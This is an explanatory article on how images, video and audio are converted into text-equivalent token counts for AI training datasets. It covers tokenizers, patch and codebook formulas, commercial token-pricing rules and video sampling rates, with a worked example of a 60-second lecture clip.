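# Converting images, video and audio into token counts and information-equivalent measures

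## What a token is and why images, video and audio need a conversion

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns mainly by predicting text one small piece, or token, at a time. Engineers measure the size of a training dataset in tokens, now usually trillions of them. Many recent models also learn from images, video and audio, which have no natural token count. Anyone who wants a single total for all of this data has to choose a conversion factor, which is the number of text tokens that a photograph or a second of film is worth. The total is then given in text-equivalent tokens, meaning the number of text tokens that someone judges to be worth the same as the data. The choice of factor matters most in forecasts of when AI developers will run out of human-made data, because a higher factor makes the world's supply look larger.

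### How text becomes tokens

A token is one position in the sequence that a model processes. In text, it is usually a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes two stages in this process. Developers first build a fixed vocabulary from a large sample of text. In byte-pair encoding, a standard method, a program repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. The tokenizer then applies those merges to new text and converts each token to an ID number for the model. The seven tokenizers compared in *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) have vocabularies of between about 50,000 and 262,000 entries.

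Word fragments are a compromise between single characters and whole words. Single characters would need only a tiny vocabulary but would make every sequence very long. Whole words would keep sequences short, but the model couldn't process any word missing from its vocabulary. *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) gives an example tokenizer in which "trumpet" is a single token and the less common "flugelhorn" is four: "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". The split loses no information, because joining the four tokens gives back the original word.

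### How closely text tokenizers agree

Two companies that build their tokenizers separately end up with different vocabularies, so their token counts for the same page differ. The difference is small for ordinary English. Roberts and colleagues found that the twelve-word sentence "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing" takes 18 tokens in Meta's first Llama models, 15 in Llama 3 and 16 in Llama 4.

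Villalobos, Ho and colleagues ran three tokenizers over 1,000 random web pages for the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, a forecast of when developers will exhaust public text. The tokenizers averaged 621, 645 and 653 tokens per page, a spread of about 5%, with 4.2 to 4.4 characters per token. Words in that sample average 5.5 characters, counting the space, which gives the figure of 0.8 words per token (4.4 / 5.5). They also compared newer tokenizers on three very different kinds of text. The table shows the characters per token they measured, with the ratio of the highest to the lowest in the last column.

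| Text | Mixtral-7B | Command R+ | GPT-4 | Highest / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English books | 3.80 | 4.17 | 4.31 | 1.13 |
| Computer code | 2.88 | 3.29 | 3.78 | 1.31 |
| Modern Chinese poetry | 2.17 | 3.22 | 2.10 | 1.53 |

All their measurements fall between 2 and 5 characters per token, and much of that variation comes from the kind of text. GPT-2's tokenizer alone ranges from 2.2 characters per token on mathematics problems to 4.2 on books.

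Later work mostly supports the finding that tokenizers produce similar counts for English. The counts from Gubler's seven tokenizers, which date from 2019 to 2025, differ by a factor of less than 1.1 on English web text. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses about 1.3 tokens per English word, or 0.77 words per token. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of how many tokens models use for reasoning, applied the tokenizers of mainstream models to one model's complete output and got totals within 10% of each other. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) found somewhat wider gaps, a factor of 1.22 for English and 1.09 to 1.21 for programming languages. Developers' rules of thumb give similar ratios of words to tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly four characters or three-quarters of a word, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words.

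Roberts and colleagues call the rule of three-quarters of a word per token an oversimplification. They tested ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text and found differences of 20 to 50% for most kinds, and of 100% for emojis and long strings of digits. Some of their evidence is only weakly relevant to training data, though. Words drawn at random from a dictionary database came out at 0.35 to 0.45 words per token, but running prose consists largely of common words, and for the 5,000 most common the Claude and Gemini tokenizers average well above 0.75. A warning from Anthropic supports their broader point that tokenizers can diverge. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the company told customers that the model's new tokenizer turns the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before.

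Outside English and code, tokenizers can give very different counts for the same text. *Token-as-a-Utility* found that counts for identical Tamil or Khmer text differ by a factor of more than five between tokenizers. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) trained two otherwise identical models on the same number of tokens of Nepali and English, one with a faulty tokenizer and one with a repaired version. The model with the repaired tokenizer was trained on about three times as much text.

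How much disagreement between tokenizers matters depends on what the count is for. A customer will notice a bill that rises by 35%, but a difference of 20 or even 50% is small next to the uncertainty in estimates of how much text exists. Villalobos and colleagues put the text on the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that sixteenfold range comes from not knowing how many web pages there are. They also considered counting words or bytes, but both are worse units. Words have no clear boundaries in languages without spaces and no clear meaning in code, and the choice of compression can change a byte count by orders of magnitude. The token is therefore a serviceable unit for text, most safely where English and code make up much of the data.

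### No common unit for images, video and audio

Other media have no comparable unit. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* uses records from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its notes say that dataset size has no universal unit and may be counted in tokens for text models, pictures for image models and clips for video models. It warns against comparing systems directly across domains.

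European law has the same gap. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has them report the size of each medium separately, in one of three broad ranges. For a model called Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists 17 trillion tokens of text, between 1 million and 1 billion images, and between 10,000 and 1 million hours of audio. Adding these up requires one conversion factor for images and another for audio, and even then the image total could be off by a factor of a thousand.

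Units vary within a single medium too. Among the image datasets on the Apertus list, one has 12 million images, another has 100 million image-text pairs, a third has 85 million "samples", and a fourth is measured in trillions of tokens. Estimates of all the world's data tend to use bytes. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that people and machines create, capture or copy 33 billion terabytes of data each year, with no breakdown by medium.

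Google counts image files and other non-text input in tokens for its Gemini models. Such a raw token count, meaning the number of sequence positions that a given tokenizer produces from an image, clip or recording, depends on the model designer's decisions as well as the content. Text is a string of symbols that its writers chose, and the same letter combinations recur throughout English, so engineers working independently still merge many of the same ones. A photograph is a grid of colour values with nothing in it that corresponds to a word. The designer decides how finely to cut it into patches (small squares, each of which becomes one token), how many frames of a video the model gets, and how many slices to take from a second of sound. Two teams can therefore get very different counts from the same photograph without either making a mistake.

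### Dataset size, stock, loss and compute

Forecasts of data exhaustion compare dataset size with stock. Dataset size is the number of tokens in a training set, counting each token once even if the developer trains the model on it several times. Stock is the total amount of human-made data of a given kind that could be used for training. Exhaustion occurs when dataset size reaches the stock, which Villalobos and colleagues expected to happen for public text between 2026 and 2032.

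Researchers judge whether more data has made a model predict better by whether it lowers cross-entropy loss, the average number of bits needed to encode the next token using the model's predictions. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, encoding that token takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit when *p* is one half and about ten when *p* is one in a thousand.

Because tokenizers cut text into pieces of different lengths, loss per token is not comparable between them. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces the usual remedy back to Claude Shannon, who in 1951 measured English in bits per letter. The modern version is bits per byte, and *From Characters to Tokens* (2025) gives the identity behind it:

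total bits = tokens × bits per token = bytes × bits per byte

A loss of 4 bits per token, at 4 bytes per token, is therefore 1 bit per byte.

Compute-optimal training means choosing the size of the model and of the dataset to get the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Two approximations describe it:

C = 6ND  
D = 20N

C is the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens. Combining C = 6ND with D = 20N gives C = 0.3D², so doubling the data takes four times the computation. The ratio of 20 is named after Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which works out to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

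Developers now routinely exceed that ratio, since a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a large one. A table from Epoch AI lists 38.5 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1-405B and 400 per active parameter for DeepSeek-V3, which uses only a fraction of its parameters on any one token. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of data to active parameters in models with downloadable weights has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and recent ones are at about 20 times the Chinchilla level.

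### Three questions behind one word

The two formulas use D in different ways, and the difference matters once the data includes more than text. The 6 in C = 6ND counts arithmetic, and the main model does about the same arithmetic for every position, whether it holds a piece of a word or a piece of a picture. C = 6ND therefore still gives roughly the right amount of compute when D includes image patches. The 20 in D = 20N is an empirical result from training on text and depends on how much a model learns from each text token, so there is no evidence that it holds for image patches.

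So "how many tokens is this video?" can mean how many positions the model must process, how many bits of information the video holds after leaving out whatever is predictable from the rest, or how much training on the video improves the model.

Even in text, token count, information content and training value can differ. Roberts and colleagues included the first 100,000 digits of π in their test material. The digits fill tens of thousands of token positions. A language model can do little better than guess each digit from ten possibilities, so each takes about 3.3 bits to encode, more than a good model needs for a character of English prose. But a developer would gain almost nothing by adding the digits to a training set.

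For ordinary prose, the token count is a rough stand-in for all three. *Token-as-a-Utility* calculates that an output token can take 22.5 times as much of a processor's capacity when a model serves one request at a time as when it serves seventy together. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers can train on only 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly compromising performance. Splitting text into fewer tokens does not reliably improve performance. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* reports a 2024 experiment with eighteen tokenizer variants and fifty-four training runs in which token counts had only a weak relation to accuracy.

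Token count is a much less reliable proxy with images, video and audio, and cost, information and training value each need their own measurement. The following sections cover these three in order, then the conversion factors that forecasters chose.

### A running example

The calculations throughout use one example clip, a 60-second video of one person lecturing, at 1280×720 pixels and 30 frames per second. The speaker says 150 words, a normal pace towards the fast end of the 100 to 160 words a minute that Villalobos and colleagues give for human speech. At 0.8 words per token, the transcript is 150 / 0.8 = 187.5, or about 190 tokens. OpenAI's rule of three-quarters of a word per token gives 200, and the low end of Google's range, 0.6 words per token, gives 250.

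## Counting tokens in an image

A single frame of the lecture video contains 1280 × 720 = 921,600 pixels. A model that treated every pixel as a token would need that many positions for one frame, so designers group the pixels first.

### Cutting an image into patches

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced what is now the standard method. Their Vision Transformer uses the same type of network as a large language model, with small squares of an image in place of words. It cuts the image into patches of p × p pixels. For an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, the number of patches is

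n = (H / p) × (W / p)

An image of 224×224 pixels with p = 16 gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch starts as a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies this list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. It then processes the 196 vectors as it would 196 text tokens. The original design adds one more position, whose output the model uses to classify the image, so the sequence length is 197.

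Patches are necessary because a transformer compares every position with every other, so computation grows with the square of the sequence length. A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, which make about 2.5 billion pairs, but only 38,416 pairs of patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues mention an earlier model that used 2×2-pixel patches and could handle only small images.

Halving the patch side p quadruples the token count. A 224×224-pixel image gives 49 tokens with 32-pixel patches, 196 with 16-pixel patches and 784 with 8-pixel patches. The count also rises with resolution, which can change during training. For their best results, Dosovitskiy and colleagues finished training at a higher resolution than they started with. One version kept its 16-pixel patches but ended at 512×512 pixels, giving 1,024 tokens per image.

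The lecture frame has 80 × 45 = 3,600 patches at p = 16. That is about nineteen times the 190 tokens in the transcript of the whole minute.

### Merged patches, native resolution and tiles

Many later models shorten the sequence by merging neighbouring patches. If a model combines each block of m × m patches into one token, the formula becomes

n = (H / mp) × (W / mp)

With m = 2, the count falls to a quarter, so the lecture frame takes about 900 tokens, or 920 if the model pads the image to make the number of rows even. The merging usually happens after a vision encoder, the part of the model that turns patches into vectors, has processed all the patches. The encoder still handles 3,600 positions, and only the language model gets the shorter sequence. Merging 16-pixel patches produces the same final count as using unmerged 32-pixel patches, but it starts from finer detail.

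Early image models resized every picture to one fixed square, so every picture had the same count. A native-resolution encoder keeps the picture's own size and shape. Few pictures divide evenly into patches, so the formula rounds up to whole patches in each direction:

n = ⌈H / p⌉ × ⌈W / p⌉

The original Vision Transformer could accept sequences of different lengths, but its position vectors were trained at one resolution, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues had to interpolate them for any other.

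Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who send images to Claude, gives the rounded formula with p = 28. By this formula, the lecture frame comes to 46 × 26 = 1,196 tokens. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* adds that the system pads each image at the bottom and right to the next multiple of 28 pixels, so some edge tokens partly represent blank space.

Native resolution also needs an upper limit, because a very large photograph could otherwise fill the model's whole input. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards take up to 4,784 tokens per image, and older ones up to 1,568. The system shrinks anything larger until it fits. In Anthropic's example, an A4 page scanned at 1075×1520 pixels would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens at full size, so for older models it is shrunk to 924×1307 pixels, which needs 33 × 47 = 1,551.

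Other systems cut a large image into tiles, which are squares much bigger than a patch. Each tile yields a fixed number of tokens t whatever it shows, and some systems add a base amount b for the image as a whole. With tiles of s × s pixels, the formula is

n = b + t × ⌈H / s⌉ × ⌈W / s⌉

OpenAI uses this rule for GPT-4o, with s = 512, t = 170 and b = 85, after shrinking any image whose shorter side exceeds 768 pixels. The lecture frame needs 3 × 2 = 6 tiles, so it takes 85 + 6 × 170 = 1,105 tokens. Tiling makes the count jump at certain sizes. A 512×512-pixel image takes 255 tokens, and a 513×513-pixel image takes 765.

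### Discrete tokens and codebooks

The patch tokens described so far are continuous. Each is a list of hundreds of numbers that can take any value, so there is no vocabulary of possible patches. Text tokens are discrete, because each is one entry in a fixed list. Some designers give images a fixed list as well, mainly so that a model can generate pictures the way it generates text. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, set out the usual procedure:

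1. An encoder shrinks the image to a coarse grid. Each cell of the grid holds a vector that summarises one region of the image.
2. A quantizer compares that vector with every entry in a codebook, the fixed set of vectors that serves as the vocabulary, and finds the nearest one.
3. The quantizer replaces the vector with the index number of that entry. This number is the token.
4. To turn tokens back into a picture, a decoder looks up the entries and reconstructs the pixels from them.

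Engineers train the encoder, codebook and decoder together. They reward reconstructions that are close to the original and that a second network can't easily distinguish from real images.

If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor d, the count is

n = (H / d) × (W / d)

This is the patch formula with d in place of p. *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (Yu, Weber et al., 2024) gives 4, 8 and 16 as the most common values of d. With these values, a 256×256-pixel image becomes 4,096, 1,024 and 256 tokens, respectively.

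The value of d doesn't fully determine the token count. Most systems list the tokens of one grid row by row, but Tian and colleagues encode each image as a series of grids, from a single token up to the full grid, so that their model can generate a picture from coarse to fine. For a 256×256 image with d = 16, the last grid has 256 tokens, and the coarser grids add to that total.

Whether image tokens are discrete or continuous affects what a model can learn from an image. Discrete tokens come from a codebook, so the model can assign a probability to every possible next image token, and engineers can compute cross-entropy loss as they do for text. This doesn't work for continuous tokens because there is no list of options to assign probabilities to. Models that take images as input but don't generate them commonly have no loss on the image positions. They learn by predicting the text that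 goes with the image, so a thousand image tokens in their training data add context but no predictions.

Continuous and discrete tokens also preserve different information. Continuous tokens avoid the error from rounding to the nearest code, and they suit models that answer questions about images. Many of these models use an encoder like CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. Yu and colleagues point out that images reconstructed from CLIP's output have similar content to the original but differ in layout and fine detail. Discrete tokenizers are trained to reconstruct images, so they keep more of an image's appearance.

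### Codebook size

Two discrete tokenizers can produce the same number of tokens with very different vocabularies. Chameleon, a 2024 model from Meta that both reads and generates images, turns a 512×512 image into 1,024 tokens from a codebook, or vocabulary, of 8,192 entries. Codebooks stayed near that size for years. *Language Model Beats Diffusion* (2023) explains that larger codebooks improved reconstructions but, beyond a certain size, worsened the images a model generated.

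The same paper introduces MAGVIT-v2, a tokenizer for images and video that avoids this problem by dropping the search for the nearest entry. Its encoder outputs 18 numbers for each cell and keeps only the sign of each. The 18 signs give 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible tokens, a vocabulary as large as those of the biggest text tokenizers. At d = 16, MAGVIT-v2 turns a 256×256 image into 256 tokens.

*Language Model Beats Diffusion* measures reconstructions with FID, a standard score that compares the statistics of a set of reconstructed or generated images with those of real ones, where lower is better. On 128×128-pixel images, enlarging the codebook improved FID from 2.48 to 1.34. The formula for n does not include codebook size, so a raw token count does not reflect this gain. Adjusting for codebook size requires counting in bits.

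*Emu3.5* (2025) describes a newer tokenizer, with 131,072 codes, that reconstructs images better than its predecessor in Emu3 while using a quarter of the tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains that this tokenizer maps each block of 16×16 pixels to one code, so a 512×512 image becomes 1,024 tokens. It accepts images of any shape. The lecture frame comes to 3,600 tokens, compared with about 14,400 for Emu3.

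The two papers differ on how Emu3.5's tokenizer was trained. *Apertus 1.5* describes the training as pure pixel reconstruction. *Emu3.5*, the first-hand account, reports that the training also used features from SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, to make the tokens carry more meaning.

Such a change of tokenizer would also affect the token counts in research on how much data a model needs. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, used the Emu3.5 tokenizer for the images in a set of 268 training experiments, with up to 25 billion vision tokens in the image-only runs. Emu3's tokenizer would have turned the same images into about four times as many tokens.

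Apertus 1.5 uses the Emu3.5 tokenizer too. At 512×512 pixels each, its 1 million to 1 billion training images would come to somewhere between 1 billion and 1 trillion tokens. Emu3's tokenizer would quadruple both ends of that range.

### What an image loses at 32 tokens

A grid tokenizer uses as many tokens for a stretch of blank wall as for a face of the same size. Yu and colleagues designed TiTok to avoid this waste. Its encoder processes the 256 patches of a 256×256 image together with 32 extra vectors, so information from the whole image can flow into those vectors. It then discards the patches and replaces each of the 32 vectors with one of 4,096 codes. No token corresponds to a particular place in the image, and the designer can set the number of tokens directly.

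Reconstructions from 32 tokens have an FID of 2.21, slightly better than the 2.28 of an earlier tokenizer that uses 256. A version with 64 tokens scores 1.70. Yu and colleagues found that quality rose with the number of tokens up to about 128 and then barely improved. Part of the saving in tokens comes from using a larger network. The 32-token version is built on a model size with 307 million parameters, and the 128-token version on one with 22 million. A larger decoder can presumably store more about what pictures usually look like, so the tokens need to specify less.

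Short sequences work well for generating pictures. With 32 tokens per image instead of 256, the image generator trained 12.8 times as fast and produced better pictures, even though the reconstructions were worse. Yu and colleagues also found that as the number of tokens fell, a simple classifier recognised the subject of an image more accurately from the encoder's output. When there are few tokens, they seem to record mainly what kind of thing the picture shows.

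Compressing an image this far loses specific detail. Thirty-two tokens, each one of 4,096 codes, carry at most 384 bits, or 48 bytes, about as much as a short line of plain text. The decoder fills in the rest with something plausible. A reconstructed face can look realistic but match no real person, and small print can turn into shapes that only resemble letters. FID is a poor test for such errors because it compares sets of images and doesn't check whether a particular word or person was preserved.

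*TokBench* (2025) does test this, using images full of text and faces. It measures whether the text in a reconstruction is still legible and whether each face still matches the original. Existing tokenizers have especially great difficulty with small text and small faces. The tokenizer in *InsightTok* (2026), designed to preserve text and faces, beats earlier discrete tokenizers on all of these measures. A very short code for the lecture frame might preserve "a person in front of a screen" but lose the speaker's identity and the words on the screen.

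### What AI companies charge for an image

Developers pay for commercial models by the token, so the companies that sell them publish rules for counting the tokens in an image. These token counts are easy to look up, which makes them tempting to use as conversion factors, and Epoch AI's forecasters drew on such counts.

Google publishes two different rules. Google's general guide to tokens counts 258 tokens for an image of up to 384 pixels on each side, and splits larger images into 768×768-pixel tiles of 258 tokens each. The lecture frame would need two tiles, or 516 tokens. Google's *Media resolution* gives a default of about 1,120 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, with settings from 280 to 2,240. The 1,120 figure is probably right for current models, because the table in *Media resolution* names them and the page states that the default differs from that of earlier versions.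 The 258 figure appears to be left over from those versions.

For its current models, OpenAI counts patches of 32×32 pixels and multiplies the number of patches by a factor that depends on the model. The multiplier for GPT-6 Astra is 1.2, so the lecture frame, with 40 × 23 = 920 patches, counts as 1,104 tokens.

The table compares these charges with the counts from the tokenizers, each for an image size that the system handles without resizing. The last column gives the number of pixels per token.

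| System | Image size | Tokens | Codebook | Pixels per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, p = 16 | 224×224 | 196 | none | 256 |
| Chameleon | 512×512 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 256 |
| MAGVIT-v2 | 256×256 | 256 | 262,144 | 256 |
| Emu3.5 | 512×512 | 1,024 | 131,072 | 256 |
| TiTok, shortest version | 256×256 | 32 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Google, tile rule | 768×768 | 258 | – | 2,286 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 1024×1024 | 1,229 | – | 853 |
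| Anthropic, Claude | 1000×1000 | 1,296 | – | 772 |

Four of the systems use one token per 256 pixels because they follow the convention of working with 16×16 blocks. Their codebooks differ in size by a factor of up to 32, and the Vision Transformer has no codebook. Across the whole table, pixels per token vary ninefold.

Token charges are a guide to what an image costs to process but a poor measure of what it contains. The formulas use only the image's width and height, the choice of model and the customer's settings, so a completely black frame is charged as many tokens as a slide of the same size full of equations. The choice of model can matter more than the picture. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both cut the lecture frame into six tiles, but the mini model's charge is 2,833 + 6 × 5,667 = 36,835 tokens, 33 times that for GPT-4o, although the mini model does not get 33 times as much out of the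 picture. OpenAI probably sells the mini model's tokens at a much lower price and raises the count to keep the price of an image roughly level.

Customers can also change the count by choosing a detail setting. At "low", GPT-6 Astra shrinks the lecture frame to 512×288 pixels and counts it as 173 tokens instead of 1,104. According to OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6000×6000-pixel image sent to GPT-5.6 has 2,500 patches at the "high" setting and 35,344 at its original size. The system rejects the original-size version because it exceeds the 30,000-patch limit.

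Google advises developers that raising the setting from 560 to 1,120 tokens per page rarely improves how well the model reads the text of a standard document.

These figures are also an unreliable guide to training data because they apply to using a finished model. A developer can train on smaller versions of the same images, or change the resolution partway through training, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues did.

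### How resolution alone moves the count

The table below shows token counts for the same lecture frame at different resolutions. The first column of counts uses 16-pixel patches, rounded up. The Claude columns follow Anthropic's two size limits, and the last column is for GPT-6 Astra at its default setting.

| Resolution | 16-pixel patches | Claude, older models | Claude, 4.7 and later | GPT-6 Astra |
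|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640×360 | 920 | 299 | 299 | 288 |
| 1280×720 | 3,600 | 1,196 | 1,196 | 1,104 |
| 1920×1080 | 8,160 | 1,560 | 2,691 | 2,448 |
| 3840×2160 | 32,400 | 1,560 | 4,784 | 9,792 |

The plain patch count grows 35-fold from the smallest version to the largest. The count for older Claude models grows only about fivefold and then stops, because the system shrinks both of the larger versions to 1456×819 pixels. The three commercial counts are within 10% of each other at 1280×720 but differ by a factor of six at 3840×2160.

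The token count for a large collection of images therefore depends on the image size assumed. With 16-pixel patches, a billion photographs come to 196 billion tokens at 224×224 pixels and 32 trillion at 3840×2160. The larger figure is nearly twice the 17 trillion tokens of text in Apertus 1.5's training data.

Some of the extra tokens represent real detail, since a sharper recording may make the writing on a slide readable. But enlarging the existing 1280×720 frame to 3840×2160 by interpolating between its pixels would also raise the count from 3,600 to 32,400, without adding detail.

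## Counting tokens in video

The 60-second lecture video has 30 frames a second, or 1,800 in all. At 3,600 patches per frame it comes to 6,480,000 tokens, over 30,000 times as many as the 190 in its transcript. A model that accepts a million tokens at once could hold about nine seconds of it, so designers have to reduce the count. The number of tokens per second of video, r, depends on three quantities:

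r = f × n / c

The frame sampling rate f is the number of frames per second that the model receives, and n is the number of tokens per frame. The temporal compression c is the number of neighbouring frames that share one set of tokens.

The camera's frame rate sets only an upper limit on f. The model's developer picks a default below that limit, which customers can often override. The resolution and the tokenizer determine n, as they do for a still picture. The tokenizer's designers fix c during training, so changing c requires training a new tokenizer.

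There are two main designs. In one, the system picks a few frames and encodes each as a separate image, so c is 1 and the reduction in tokens comes from a low f. In the other, it keeps most frames and encodes short blocks of them jointly, so much of the reduction comes from c.

### Encoding sampled frames separately

Google's Gemini models sample one frame per second of video by default. Google's guide for Gemini 3.5 Flash gives a flat rate of 263 tokens per second, or 15,780 for a 60-second video. Of the 263 tokens, 258 represent the frame, the same number as for a small image. The other five are probably the timestamp that Google adds every second.

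The newer version of the guide is inconsistent. Google still lists 263 tokens per second there, but also gives about 100 by default and about 300 at high resolution, and it counts a 60-second video as 6,000 tokens. The lower default is probably right for current models, because it agrees with two other pages. In its guide to video, Google counts 66 tokens for a low-resolution frame and 32 for a second of sound, a total of 98. For Gemini 3 models, Google gives a default of 70 tokens per video frame and 1,120 per still image, so the same picture takes 16 times as many tokens as a still image than as a video frame.

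Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) used the same design for training in *Beyond Language Modeling*. They trained models from scratch on text and raw video at one frame per second, shrinking each frame to 224×224 pixels and encoding it separately. When they trained directly on pixels, they used patches of 14×14 pixels, which gives 256 tokens per frame, almost the same as Google's old rate. One of their training mixtures had 520 billion tokens of video, or about 560,000 hours at this rate.

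A model can follow movement even when each frame is encoded separately. In Tong and colleagues' model, the tokens of each frame can draw on those of all earlier frames, so the model can detect that a speaker has walked across the stage. But it has no information about what happened between sampled frames. At one frame per second, an event that lasts 0.3 seconds has a 30% chance of appearing in a frame. The sampled frames could miss almost all of a tennis serve, though they would lose little of a lecture. Google warns that fast action can lose detail at this rate.

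Small text is harder to read when n, the number of tokens per frame, is low. If 258 tokens represent a 1280×720 frame, each covers the equivalent of a 60×60-pixel square. With 70 tokens, the square grows to about 115×115 pixels, large enough to contain several lines of small print on a slide. Google recommends higher resolution for reading fine text. Raising the frame rate f would not help much, since it would mostly produce more copies of the same blurred slide.

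### Encoding blocks of frames together

Models that generate video need smooth motion, so one frame per second is far too few. Their tokenizers usually encode several frames at once. MAGVIT-v2, the tokenizer for images and video described earlier, works this way, and so do the tokenizers that the chipmaker NVIDIA built for Cosmos, its family of models for simulating the physical world. NVIDIA's technical paper, *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), describes the procedure:

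1. The tokenizer sets the first frame apart and puts the following frames into groups of four.
2. A wavelet transform, a fixed mathematical operation that separates coarse structure from fine detail, shrinks the groups fourfold in width, height and time.
3. Trained layers compress the result further. They combine each group with earlier ones but never with later ones.
4. The output is a grid of tokens, each of which stands for a small box of video, for example 8 frames deep and 8×8 pixels across.

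Because the first frame stands alone, the same tokenizer also works on still images, and NVIDIA can train one model on both. For a clip of F frames, with temporal compression c and spatial compression s, the count is

tokens = (1 + (F − 1) / c) × (H / s) × (W / s)

One set of NVIDIA's Cosmos models uses an 8×8×8 tokenizer, which compresses video by a factor of 8 in time, height and width. The models then merge each 2×2 block of tokens, which raises the factor for height and width to 16. A clip of 121 frames at 1280×704 pixels therefore becomes 16 × 44 × 80 = 56,320 tokens, or about 14,000 tokens per second of video at 30 frames per second.

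More compression makes the reconstruction less accurate. The table shows NVIDIA's PSNR results on DAVIS, a standard set of test videos. PSNR measures how closely the reconstructed pixels match the originals. Higher is better, and a fall of 3 means the average squared error has doubled.

| Compression | Relative token count | PSNR, continuous tokens | PSNR, discrete tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×8×8 | 1 | 32.8 | 28.8 |
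| 8×8×8 | 1/2 | 30.6 | 27.5 |
| 8×16×16 | 1/8 | 27.6 | 25.1 |

Cutting the number of continuous tokens to an eighth raises the squared error by a factor of about 3.3. A second score, which compares the motion as well as the appearance of real and reconstructed videos, gets almost six times worse. NVIDIA acknowledges that the heaviest compression sometimes distorts the picture, and it trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model to repair the output.

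The two designs therefore tend to lose different information. A sampler can skip a brief event. A block tokenizer receives the frames in which the event occurs, but it encodes each group of eight frames as one set of tokens, so a fast-moving hand may be blurred. Both have trouble with small text when each token covers a large area.

NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a successor that uses both designs in one model. To interpret a video, the model encodes frames separately, with one token per 32×32 pixels. In pre-training, NVIDIA limited this input to 8,192 tokens per video, enough for about nine lecture frames at full size or 60 frames at about 137 tokens each. To generate video, the model uses a block tokenizer with a compression of 4×32×32, so the same clip can have two different token counts.

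### Sampling rates that vary

The formula treats f as a constant, but it varies in several recent systems. Google lets developers set the frame rate, such as one frame every two seconds for a mostly static video. NVIDIA trained the generator in Cosmos 3 on video at 10 to 30 frames per second. NVIDIA numbered the frames by real time instead of by their order so that the model could distinguish a low frame rate from fast motion.

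NVIDIA also varied the resolution. A widescreen frame is 320×192 pixels at the lowest setting and 1280×720 at the highest, so each group of four frames becomes 60 or about 900 tokens. A second of video can come to 150 tokens at 10 frames per second and the lowest resolution (10 / 4 × 60), or 6,750 at 30 frames per second and the highest (30 / 4 × 900). The low-resolution stream used the whole dataset, including clips sharp enough for the other streams, so the same footage could enter a single training run at rates that differ by a factor of 45.

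In September 2026, Google introduced what it calls agentic video understanding. According to the technology site tbreak, the model chooses which parts of a video to load, at what speed, and whether to use the frames, the sound or the transcript. In Google's example, a one-hour lecture takes about 1.08 million tokens with fixed sampling and might take 108,000 with the new method. The first figure assumes the high-resolution rate of 300 tokens per second. At the default rate of 100, fixed sampling would need 360,000 tokens, so the saving would be smaller.

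According to Google, the method uses up to 88% fewer tokens and raises accuracy by up to 7%. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that these figures come from different tests, and that the test with the largest reduction in tokens had the smallest gain in accuracy. Google still recommends fixed sampling for short clips when speed matters, and for work that needs precision throughout a clip.

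With this kind of sampling, a video's token count depends on the question as well as the recording. If a customer asks for the lecturer's main arguments, the transcript may be enough, and the model may load few frames or none. A question about a diagram on the fourth slide needs frames, but only from one part of the lecture. The token count therefore can't measure how much data the recording holds.

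### The lecture video at nine different rates

The table applies the formula to the lecture video, leaving out sound. The figures for block tokenizers exclude the small addition for the first frame. NVIDIA's models work on short clips, so the video would have to be split first.

| Method | Frames per second (f) | Tokens per frame (n) | Temporal compression (c) | Tokens per second | Tokens in 60 seconds |
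|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16-pixel patches, all frames | 30 | 3,600 | 1 | 108,000 | 6,480,000 |
| Cosmos tokenizer, 8×8×8 | 30 | 14,400 | 8 | 54,000 | 3,240,000 |
| Cosmos tokenizer, 8×16×16 | 30 | 3,600 | 8 | 13,500 | 810,000 |
| Cosmos 3 generator, fastest rate | 30 | 900 | 4 | 6,750 | 405,000 |
| All 16-pixel patches, 1 frame per second | 1 | 3,600 | 1 | 3,600 | 216,000 |
| Cosmos 3 generator, slowest rate | 10 | 900 | 4 | 2,250 | 135,000 |
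| Google, older rule | 1 | 263 | 1 | 263 | 15,780 |
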